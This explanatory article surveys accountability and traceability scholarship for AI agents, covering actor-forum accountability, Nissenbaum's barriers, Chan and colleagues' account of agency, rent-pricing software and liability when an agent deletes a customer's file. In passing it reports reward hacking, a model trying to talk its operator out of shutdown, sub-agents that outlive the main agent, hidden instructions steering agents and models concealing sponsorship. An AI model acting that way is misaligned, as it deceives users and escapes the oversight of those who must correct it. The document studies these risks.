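# Harms and Traceability of AI Agents in Accountability Scholarship

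## Accountability for computer systems before AI agents

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world directly, without a person specifying the method or approving each step. Most current agents combine a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with software that lets it search websites, run code, send messages or spend money. When an agent causes harm, people will want to know who must answer for it and whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. Since 2023, researchers in computer science, law and philosophy have argued that agents make both questions harder to answer than earlier software did, and have proposed ways to trace what agents do. Most of their vocabulary predates AI agents and comes largely from political science and a 1996 paper about ordinary software.

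### Where the research appears

Much of this work came out at two annual conferences, both of which began in 2018. One is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (ACM FAccT), which belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists. It grew out of a workshop on machine learning and first met at New York University's law school under the name FAT*, with 17 peer-reviewed papers. It joined the ACM in 2019 and took its present name in 2020. The organisers focused on systems that filter, score and recommend, and so make or inform decisions about credit, insurance, parole or immigration. They ask authors to consider not only technical remedies for bias but also whether institutions should hand such decisions to software at all.

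AIES, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, is a joint venture of the same society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its chairs come from computer science, law, social science and philosophy. The call for papers for AIES (2026) listed redress for people harmed by deployed systems and responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product. It also listed alignment, control and the safety of agents.

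### Actor and forum

In ordinary speech, accountability can mean openness, good conduct or being in charge. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, called it "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against" and said this made it hard to use. He was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to determine whether a given agency was accountable.

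Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined career, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish, but a critical report can lead a parliament to act. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only providing information.

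Transparency alone is not accountability in Bovens's sense, though it is a common substitute. A company that publishes long documents about its software is transparent, and a forum can use those documents. But if no particular body examines them and the company has no duty to answer questions, the company is not accountable. This limits the proposals for tracing AI agents, since nearly all of them are proposals to produce information.

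*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from the definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The accountable party might be one that did not cause the harm but has the money to repair it or the knowledge to explain it. If a system makes more errors for one group of people and a member of that group is harmed, it may be unclear whether the developer owes an answer to that person or to everyone who faced the risk.

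### Nissenbaum's four barriers

A quarter of a century earlier, in a 1996 paper, one of the co-authors, Helen Nissenbaum, had warned that as computers took over consequential work, more harms would occur for which nobody stepped forward to answer, sometimes out of real puzzlement and sometimes out of evasion. She used the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Accountable people step forward to answer for such harms, whereas liability concerns who must pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and counts Nissenbaum among the writers who put answerability first.

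The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, illustrates her concern. It gave patients significant overdoses in six accidents between 1985 and 1987. Unlike earlier models, which relied on hardware for safety, it relied mainly on software, some of it carried over from its predecessor. When patients complained of burns, the manufacturer thought such burns impossible. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, describes assurances of safety alongside inadequate repairs. Investigators later concluded that the company had kept poor records of how it designed the software.

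Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, and in 2022 she and her co-authors examined how machine learning affects each. In machine learning, a training procedure derives a system's behaviour from data, so programmers do not write out its rules.

The barrier of *many hands* arises because software is the work of many people, none of whom made all the decisions. Companies split a program among teams, the teams borrow modules from elsewhere, and the result runs alongside other programs on hardware that may be faulty. Machine learning adds more people and decisions. For example, a bank's model might turn down a loan application. One team chose the past loans the model learned from, another decided what would count as a good borrower, and a third trained many versions and kept the one with the best score. The model may also be built on a general-purpose model from a different company,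 which many other people worked on. The applicant cannot tell which of these choices led to the refusal. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless treat tracing such harms as a technical problem that engineers can address.

Nissenbaum put "bugs" in quotation marks because she was criticizing the word's use as an excuse. If everyone accepts errors as a natural hazard of software, nobody is at fault for any particular one. In 1996 a critic could dismiss this excuse as an evasion, but it is more plausible for machine learning, because even a good statistical model is sometimes wrong. Suppose a skin-cancer detector reaches 94% accuracy in testing but does markedly worse in the clinic. The developers may call the drop a bug when the true cause was careless testing, or patients who differed from those in the training data.

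People sometimes blame the computer for a mistake, as when a clerk says the system got it wrong. In a small study, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates and found that 83% attributed some decision-making or intention to computers, and 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in causing the death but has no intentions. Machine learning gives developers a more respectable excuse, the error rate. If a cancer detector gives six wrong readings in every hundred, both in testing and in the clinic, its makers can point to that rate whenever it misses a tumour, as if the rate were a fact of nature and not a level that people chose to accept. Cooper and colleagues observe that a company can switch between excuses, calling a mistake a bug when the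 error rate will not excuse it, or saying the system performed to specification when nobody accepts that the mistake was a bug.

*Ownership without liability* is the barrier that arises when software firms claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for what the products do. The disclaimers appear in terms of service, which most people have accepted, usually by clicking a box. Some sellers of machine-learning systems add to this barrier by refusing outside audits on the ground of trade secrecy. Others shift blame to the customer. The 2022 paper cites accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature, where the maker can say that the driver misused the system even when unclear or misleading claims about its proper use contributed to the problem.

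Cooper and colleagues propose standards of care and audits (structured tests of a system against a stated question) at each stage of development. For harms that many people contributed to, they favour strict liability, which makes the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault. They cite algorithmic fairness as evidence that barriers to accountability can weaken. Researchers in that field could have dismissed discriminatory results as bugs or as statistically inevitable, but they came to expect developers to correct them. The example is reasonable evidence about a research community's norms, but much weaker evidence about whether people who suffered discrimination ever got an answer.

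Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that talk of barriers to accountability is too hopeful. Nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. If a system is the only actor anyone can identify, a forum has no one to question, and better standards will not change that. They call this "constitutive unaccountability", meaning that no effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays as it is. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since both hold that software cannot bear blame, and Nguyen and colleagues allow that a changed arrangement could make accountability possible again. Strict liability would be such a change. Their argument applies most strongly to remedies that improve documentation but leave the arrangement as it is.

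### Traceability

Still, a forum without records can ask very little. *Outlining Traceability* (Joshua Kroll, 2021) proposed traceability as the principle that turns accountability into requirements on computer systems. For Kroll, traceability means establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. The records have to connect the system's mechanical operation with the human decisions behind it. In the bank example, a log of the applicant's score covers the mechanical part. Kroll's principle also calls for a record of who chose the training data, why the bank wanted the score and how it came to rely on it.

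Engineering standards define traceability differently, and *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) collects several definitions. An international software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, defines it as the degree to which one can establish relationships among items such as requirements, system elements and tests. A security principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is closer to the problem of delegation because it requires that an action be traceable to the entity on whose behalf a system takes it. For agents, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source agent, lists what an investigator must be able to reconstruct: the inputs, intermediate decisions, use of memory and calls to outside tools.

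These definitions complement each other. A complete trace would show which system did what, on whose behalf and by whose decisions. An execution log alone can satisfy the OpenClaw definition without answering Kroll's questions about purpose and design.

### How an agent books a trip

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more it acts directly in the world towards distant goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to reach them. A 2023 paper separates this into four characteristics. An image classifier has hardly any agency. A language model is not an agent on its own, since it only turns one text into another. It becomes part of an agent through a *harness* (which Chan and colleagues call scaffolding), the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools and turns its outputs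 into actions.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for a meeting on 05/03, and a hotel nearby. The harness assembles a long text for the model, containing the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools, and the agent's memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions. These might include the traveller's preference for an aisle seat. The model replies with text. If the reply includes a request to use a tool, such as a flight search for a certain date, the harness runs the search through the airline's API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The harness then adds the results to the text and runs the model again.

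This loop may repeat dozens of times. The agent may also start a *sub-agent*, such as a second copy of the model with its own instructions, to look for hotels and return a short summary. Eventually the model outputs a request to pay. The harness submits the card details and the payment goes through, quite possibly with no person watching.

Several parties stand around this small errand:

- The *operator* is the person or organisation that set the agent running and holds the account behind it. Chan and colleagues say "user".
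- The *developers* built the system. One company may have trained the model and another written the harness.
- The *deployer* runs the system and serves it to operators. It need not be a developer: Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its own products without having built the model.
- The *service providers* are the owners of the outside systems on which the agent acts, here the airline, the hotel site and the bank.
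- The *compute provider* supplies and maintains the hardware.

One firm can fill several of these roles, and the division of roles can also shift. If an operator installs an open-source harness and connects it to a model that a company serves over the internet, the company deploys only the model and the operator supplies the rest of the agent.

The parties involved do not all have access to the same information. The deployer can generally inspect all the outputs of the system it runs and could also inspect the inputs, though it may choose not to store them for privacy reasons. A service provider receives only the requests sent to its own service. Suppose a traveller wants to fly on 5 March and the agent books a flight for 3 May. The airline's records show a valid purchase. The error might have come from the wording of the request, an old note in memory, a sub-agent's summary or the date format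 of the airline's API, and only records on the agent's side can show which. Even those records would not explain why the harness allowed a non-refundable purchase without asking first. Kroll insisted that traceability include finding out who made that decision.

### Ethics research and safety research

The researchers who applied these ideas to agents worked across a divide between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics research, the tradition of FAccT, has mostly studied harms that algorithms already cause in fields such as health care, finance and policing, often to marginalized people. AI safety research has focused more on future systems and the chance that people lose control of them, with catastrophic results. The two sides disagreed partly about how capable the systems would become. Many ethics researchers saw talk of powerful future machines as hype that drew attention from present victims,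 while many safety researchers saw a focus on present failures as a refusal to prepare. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which was presented at FAccT and had a co-author from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warned against overselling models by ignoring their failures, and also against understating what they could do or might soon do. The pace of progress since then has given more support to the second warning. In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* reported that agents still sometimes struggled with simple tasks, but by 2026 Nguyen and colleagues were describing agents that carry out complex work over long periods with minimal human intervention. This progress does not settle how likely a catastrophe is, or how much attention that risk should take from the harms already under way.

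## The 2023 argument that growing agency creates distinct harms

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan and colleagues argued that developers of machine learning systems supply an objective and a training procedure, but the system arrives at its own way of reaching the objective. They wanted to counter a fairly common view in accountability research that developers control what an algorithmic system does. Nissenbaum had already described how bugs weaken people's control over software. Chan and colleagues treated agency as a separate source of harm, which can be present even when a programmer would find no bug to fix.

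Their argument has four steps:

1. Agency comes in degrees, and four characteristics of a system tend to increase it.
2. Researchers and companies are building and deploying systems with more agency, and have strong incentives to continue.
3. More agency brings harms that build up slowly, harms that weaken people's collective control over decisions, and harms that nobody has yet identified.
4. These harms are hard to notice early and hard to undo, so people should anticipate them instead of reacting afterwards.

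### The four characteristics

- *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do so.
- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
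- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

The words "as if" matter, because the authors were making no claim about consciousness or feelings. They discussed a search engine, a factory robot and a system that compiles literature reviews, but did not score them. Their definitions suggest roughly these ratings:

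| | Search engine | Factory robot | Literature-review agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: a person chooses each query and each paper | Low: engineers fix the movements in advance | High: a person supplies only the topic |
| Directness of impact | Low: a person reads and uses the results | High, but only inside the factory | Moderate: it searches unaided, but a person reads the review |
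| Goal-directedness | Moderate: it ranks pages by relevance | Moderate: it performs one fixed task | High: it selects and combines papers to produce a review |
| Long-term planning | Low: each query largely stands alone | Low: it repeats a set sequence | Moderate: each search depends on what earlier ones found |

The robot affects the physical world more directly than the literature-review agent does, yet the paper says that such robots have no agency. It evidently gives more weight to open-ended tasks and wide effects, but it provides no rule for combining the four characteristics. They are useful for comparing two systems that do the same job, but less useful for one of the paper's suggestions, that governments might ban systems above a certain threshold of agency from sectors such as finance or criminal justice.

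Other researchers have since questioned the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) criticises definitions of this kind as incomplete because they depend on terms, such as "action" and "goal", that themselves need defining. It argues instead for testing whether a system would change its behaviour if its decisions affected the world differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), think that the complexity of a goal matters more than the time it takes to reach. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent products, still adopted the original list as a loose working definition.

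### Autonomy, automated decisions and responsibility

Chan and colleagues distinguished agency from autonomy, which one robotics textbook defines as the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. A robot that welds car doors unattended all night is highly autonomous. But engineers decided in advance how it would weld, and its actions affect only the doors.

Chan and colleagues also compared systems with growing agency to automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention. FAccT researchers had studied automated decision-making for years in courts, hospitals and public services. When a benefits office uses a formula to decide who qualifies for support, officials have defined both the decision and the steps for reaching it. If the office instead told an agent to reduce fraud, the agent might choose which claimants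 to investigate, what to ask them and when to stop a payment, and it might continue for months. Chan and colleagues regarded their work as a continuation of the earlier research because many of the same harms apply to both kinds of system.

In the 2023 argument, moral responsibility stays with people. The argument uses the economic concept of a *principal* who delegates a task to an *agent* with different information and incentives. The principal can still be responsible for the result without dictating each step. For example, a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

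### Why they expected more agency

In early 2023 the evidence that agency was increasing came largely from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. Such systems had beaten leading players at Go, and Google was using reinforcement learning to control cooling in its data centres. Language models were just beginning to act. AutoGPT, a program that called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal, was new, and ChatGPT had recently gained plug-ins for using other software. The paper acknowledged that language models planned badly and made things up. It predicted only that training larger models on more data would produce appreciably more agentic systems, even without a technical breakthrough.

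They also described the incentives to build more agentic systems. Systems that need less supervision are cheaper to run, and they may find solutions that no human would have specified, as when the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and went on to win. Militaries fear falling behind their rivals, and scientists and companies gain prestige from building agents. Regulation did little to discourage this, since the European and British proposals of the time focused on particular uses of AI and did not cover the development of agentic systems. Agency could also increase unintentionally. For example, researchers had found that asking a language model to think step by step greatly improved its reasoning over several steps.

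The prediction has held up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was continuing and becoming harder to measure.

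### Systemic and delayed harm

Chan and colleagues call a harm systemic if it is embedded throughout a society, and delayed if its cause takes time to have an effect. Even a system that makes low-stakes decisions can cause both kinds of harm, because small effects accumulate.

They cited a 2022 investigation by ProPublica, an American news organisation, into rent-setting software sold by RealPage, a Texas company. The software suggested daily prices for vacant apartments using data from RealPage's clients, including private information about what nearby competitors charged. Managers could reject the suggestions, but former employees said that clients adopted up to 90% of them. RealPage sometimes advised landlords to accept more empty apartments in return for higher rents. Few tenants knew that the software existed, and they could not have inferred its use from a slightly higher rent. But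 if most landlords in a district follow suggestions from one source, a tenant looking for a cheaper apartment nearby is less likely to find one.

ProPublica called the effect on rents hard to discern because housing was already scarce. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) later tried to measure it by comparing buildings with and without pricing software in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and filled more apartments, which suggests that it helped landlords follow the market. During the recovery, those buildings charged more. The paper then modelled demand in ten cities and found that the data fitted better if landlords with the same software were maximising their joint profits than if each was maximising its own.

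Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that this added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million apartments. The figure depends heavily on the method. Their slides from the same month give $53. White House economists had estimated $70 in 2024, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. None of these figures proves that landlords agreed to fix prices, and Calder-Wang and Kim say they did not detect an act of coordination.

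In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million with tenants (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. In Bovens's terms, the companies faced consequences without a judgement on their conduct.

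The case supports the claim about slow, cumulative harm better than the claim about agency. RealPage's software pursued a measurable goal, and its impact was fairly direct because managers followed most suggestions and some versions could accept prices automatically. CRE Daily mentions the automatic feature in *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. But the software had one narrow task, and the federal government's complaint concerned choices that people at RealPage had made. A settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 would require the company to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents and to redesign features that limited price cuts. A simple formula with the same data and customers might have done similar damage.

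Recommendation systems are a better test because their training can reward long-term planning. YouTube, Meta and Spotify had all deployed recommenders that used reinforcement learning, and Chan and colleagues cited research showing that such systems have an incentive to change what users want. For example, a user might watch ten cookery videos a week. If the recommender shows her angry political videos instead, she watches only six a week for the first month, but then develops a taste for them and watches fifteen. A system that maximises this week's viewing will keep showing cookery. Over twenty weeks, however, cookery yields 200 views and politics 264, so a system that maximises viewing over the longer period will change her tastes, without anyone at the company having asked for that. How often recommenders actually change people's preferences was still an open question in 2023, and the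 evidence on social media's wider effects was mixed.

### Collective disempowerment

The second concern was *collective self-governance*, a community's ability to decide together how to run its affairs. The paper described two ways people might lose it.

In one scenario, everyone loses power to AI systems. A government might hand tax policy to a system outright, or many organisations might each delegate a little more, because doing so saves money and the risk seems too small for any one of them to worry about. People might then struggle to take control back. An objective that captures what a community wants is hard to write down, and a system that behaved well in training may act differently in new conditions. A long plan is also hard to understand by examining one decision at a time. Chan and colleagues drew here on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that people's consent to power has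 moral force only if they can know why those in power decide as they do. Writers on catastrophic risk discuss similar possibilities as "loss of control", a term whose meaning is disputed.

In the other case, power becomes concentrated among a few people. The sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade use the term *coding elite* for the software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms behind much of modern life. Chan and colleagues expected agents to strengthen this group because large companies can best afford to train the most capable systems, and agents would let those companies move into work that software could not yet do, such as running a business.

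These two outcomes can occur together, even though they seem opposed. If a city came to depend on a company's agents to run its services, the company could gain power over the city by threatening to withdraw the agents. The company might still be unable to explain why the agents had made particular decisions.

### Harms not yet identified

Some harms come from behaviour that designers did not foresee. Researchers trained a system to score points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and it learned to leave the course and turn in circles forever, earning a high score without finishing the race. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system achieves the objective it was given in an unforeseen and perhaps undesirable way. More capable systems can be more prone to it because they are better at finding such loopholes. For example, a hiring system rewarded for low staff turnover might reject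 anyone likely to receive a better offer elsewhere.

Chan and colleagues also discussed *instrumental goals*, which are goals that help a system reach other goals. Having money and not being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system might pursue either without being told to. The evidence in 2023 was slight. One study had found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express a desire for wealth, or to try to persuade its operator not to shut it down. Chan and colleagues cautioned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

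### What the 2024 paper added

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues applied the argument to language models with tools. They emphasised that agents remove people from the process. An agent can take several consequential actions before anyone notices, and operators can use it for work they do not understand. This helps criminals who lack expertise and leaves honest operators less able to recognise a malfunction. If an agent replaces a lawyer, for example, the client may not know enough law to see that the agent's advice is wrong.

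The paper's example of a delayed and diffuse harm is an agent that a company tells to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens applications, conducts interviews, makes the final choice and assesses how the new employees perform. Suppose it hires 10% of the applicants from one group and 8% of equally qualified applicants from another. A company with a hundred applicants from each group would hire ten from the first and eight from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A thousand such companies using the same agent would hire 10,000 and 8,000, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. But no single company would have those totals. The agent's own assessments would not reveal the problem either, because they would not include the good candidates it rejected.

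Agents can also affect one another. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to each other in a destabilising loop. Agents built on the same model may share a weakness, so one fault could appear in thousands of places at once.

Sub-agents add to these risks because each can malfunction or be attacked, and an operator who stops the main agent may leave them running. The authors said in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

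### Objections and replies

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, and that saying otherwise draws attention away from the organisations that build and deploy them. The disagreement with Chan and colleagues is partly about words, because Rehak's definition of agency includes intention, conscious decision and ultimately responsibility, all of which they exclude from theirs. The substantive disagreement is about control. Rehak sees a system's results as primarily the product of design decisions, while Chan and colleagues argue that if people rule out agency in software by definition, they will fail to notice when they are giving up their own agency.

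Whether talk of agency leads people to excuse one another is an empirical question. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. This shift supports the critics less than it seems to, because the second user had asked for nothing illegal and arguably deserved less blame. A further experiment added a developer that had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the harm, and its presence lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

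Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found more reason for concern. She asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents such as a photo service labelling Black people as gorillas. On average, they gave the AI less than 8%, but those who attributed more of a mind to it gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. That result is only a correlation, but Joo's experiments confirmed that seeing a mind in an AI increases the blame it receives. In one experiment, some participants read about an AI with a name, a dog and a favourite film. Such descriptions go far beyond the four characteristics, but people who read the word "agent" in the news may not make that distinction.

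Another objection is that deployed AI often does not work, so companies will hesitate to give it more freedom. Chan and colleagues agreed about the failures but thought them a weak barrier, given the hype, the money invested and companies' record of deploying faulty systems. Recent evidence supports a more modest objection, that the fastest forecasts of AI progress are doubtful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data did and 41 times as long as Google's. Agents also remain weaker where success is hard to check. When METR, the organisation behind the best-known measurements of task length, asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful,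 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Neither finding shows that companies will wait for reliable agents, and Naam's data come from companies that already use agents.

The last objection is that forecasting more agency is *techno-determinism*, the belief that technology follows an inevitable path and society must follow it. If people think agents are inevitable, they may stop holding anyone accountable for building them. Chan and colleagues replied that a person can campaign to ban a technology while also studying how to reduce its harms in case the campaign fails. They described the surrender of decisions to machines as a collective choice and discussed ways to prevent it, including limits on computing power and a regulator that would approve algorithms before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration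 does for drugs. Their reply answers the charge of determinism but is less convincing on whether such forecasts encourage investment, a concern they addressed mostly by advising researchers to frame their work carefully.

### What anticipation can establish

An argument made before a harm occurs can show how it could happen and who has reason to let it happen. That is enough to justify looking for the harm early and sometimes taking precautions, particularly if the damage would be hard to reverse. The argument cannot show how common or large the harm will be, or that agency is the cause, since shared data or the number of users might explain the same result. Experiments and simulations before release help only in part. As Chan and colleagues pointed out, finding a potential harm in a small study is a reason to investigate further, but failing to find one does not show that a system is safe.

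Measuring harm after deployment requires knowing who used the system. To study rents, Calder-Wang and Kim had to use archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. They had no access to the algorithms, so they could not explain how the apparent coordination arose.

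## Who answers when many parties share an agent's action

Suppose a small accounting firm asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database. One company trained the language model, and another built the harness and sells the agent. The agent finds a father and son with the same name and address, treats them as one person and puts the son's file on a list of 400 proposed deletions. An employee scrolls through the list and clicks "approve". The harness deletes the file permanently, and the firm has no backup. The son needed the file to contest a tax bill, and without it he loses $8,000.

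The model mistook one person for another, but the harness company allowed permanent deletion, the accounting firm kept no copies, and the employee approved the list. Theories of responsibility differ on which of these parties must answer to the son, and some writers think that nobody can answer for the harm in cases like this.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. On the usual view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine's behaviour changes with experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it, and Matthias concluded that neither could fairly be blamed. He thought society would have to accept harms for which nobody is responsible or give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic. In the accounting case,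 the model company never saw the database, the harness company did not know that two customers shared a name, and the firm's staff did not know how the model compared records.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes the debate that followed as one between "fatalists" like Matthias and "deflationists". Peter Königs, a deflationist, doubts that such gaps are a serious problem, because he thinks existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is a gap at all. He emphasised responsibility for the future, meaning who should correct a fault and prevent a repeat. The harness company could accept that duty by making deletions reversible, whether or not it was to blame for the son's loss.

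Whether anyone is at fault depends largely on how precisely they must be able to predict a harm. Nobody could have known that the agent would delete this particular file, but all the companies could have known that an agent comparing thousands of names would sometimes match the wrong people, and that permanent deletion would make those mistakes serious. That is usually enough to find fault. A gap in blame remains where everyone took reasonable precautions and the agent caused harm anyway. A court or legislature can still decide who pays, but payment alone would not tell the son what happened, so some philosophers separate gaps in blame from gaps in the duty to explain.

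### Blame on the nearest person

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that a human operator can receive too much of the blame for a failure. She called this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the operator likewise absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over in an emergency. Public discussion nevertheless focused on pilot error.

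The employee who clicked "approve" is in a similar position. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns that people who must approve many decisions quickly cannot think properly about each one. Few people would spot one wrong match among 400, especially if the screen showed only names. Yet the click leaves a clear record under the employee's name, while the decision to allow permanent deletion may be recorded in a design document at another company.

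Elish's cases show how this can happen but not how often it does. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking experiments, the user received less blame than the AI, but the user had never approved the hacking, so the experiments do not settle the question. Requiring human approval can still prevent harm, but it is a poor way to decide who was at fault unless the approver had the time, information and authority to refuse.

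### Principals, agents and the law

American agency law already covers people who delegate work to other people. A principal is liable for harm that an agent causes while acting with the principal's authority, and for its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. If the same rules covered software, the accounting firm would be liable to the son.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses these rules to analyse AI agents but does not argue that they are sufficient. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, states that "at present" a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Some legal scholars disagree with this position.

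The son could still have a claim. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe several routes in American law, which would apply to his case roughly as follows:

| Legal route | Who might have to pay | What would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Any company in the supply chain, including the model and harness companies | A defect in the design, manufacture or warnings, often without proof of carelessness |
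| Negligent selection | The accounting firm | Whether it made reasonable checks before choosing the agent |
| Negligent supervision | The accounting firm | Whether it took reasonable care to monitor and control the agent |
| Vicarious liability | The accounting firm | Whether the agent acted within its assigned work and under enough of the firm's control |

None of these routes is certain. Software has features of both a product and a service, and the rules for the two differ. Vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, does not usually extend to independent contractors, and it is unclear whether an AI agent is more like an employee or a contractor. Gabison and Xian expect companies to divide the risk by contract, but they think legislators and courts must first clarify who has which rights. A contract between the accounting firm and the harness company would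 still not bind the son.

Agency law also fits AI agents badly because it treats each link in a chain of delegation as a pair, one principal and one agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, point out that the company that trains a model, the company that runs it, the harness developer and the user all steer an AI agent at once. The user cannot see or change most of what the others have done. Outsiders can also steer the agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

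A human agent owes the principal loyalty, but an AI agent may favour the company that supplies it. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

Principals normally control human agents through pay, supervision and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work well on software. Money and the threat of prison do not necessarily affect how an AI agent behaves, and the agent may act too fast for a person to follow. Giving it its own assets to protect would create the conflict of interest that agency law is supposed to prevent. Penalties also address the wrong problem when an agent is incompetent rather than disloyal, like the one that confused father and son and gained nothing by it.

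A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs also depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that, if courts applied this rule to AI, operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs. An accounting firm that checked nothing might then face less liability than one that tried to check. A claim for negligent supervision would partly correct this, since failing to check can itself be negligent, but such a claim ordinarily requires the harm to be foreseeable. Kolt questions whether that requirement suits agents that behave unpredictably.

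Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The harness company is a strong candidate on that test because it could have kept deleted files for 30 days, for all its customers at once, at little cost. The accounting firm could have kept backups and is probably the easiest party for the son to find. The model company could have reduced the number of wrong matches, but it did not know what its model would be allowed to delete. The employee is the weakest candidate on both criteria.

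### At least one human entity

Shavit and colleagues proposed, as a minimum standard, that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes. The term includes companies and other legal entities, but not an AI system alone. The purpose is to make sure somebody has a reason to prevent harm.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to spend, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and a party that could not reasonably have prevented the mistake may have to pay for it.

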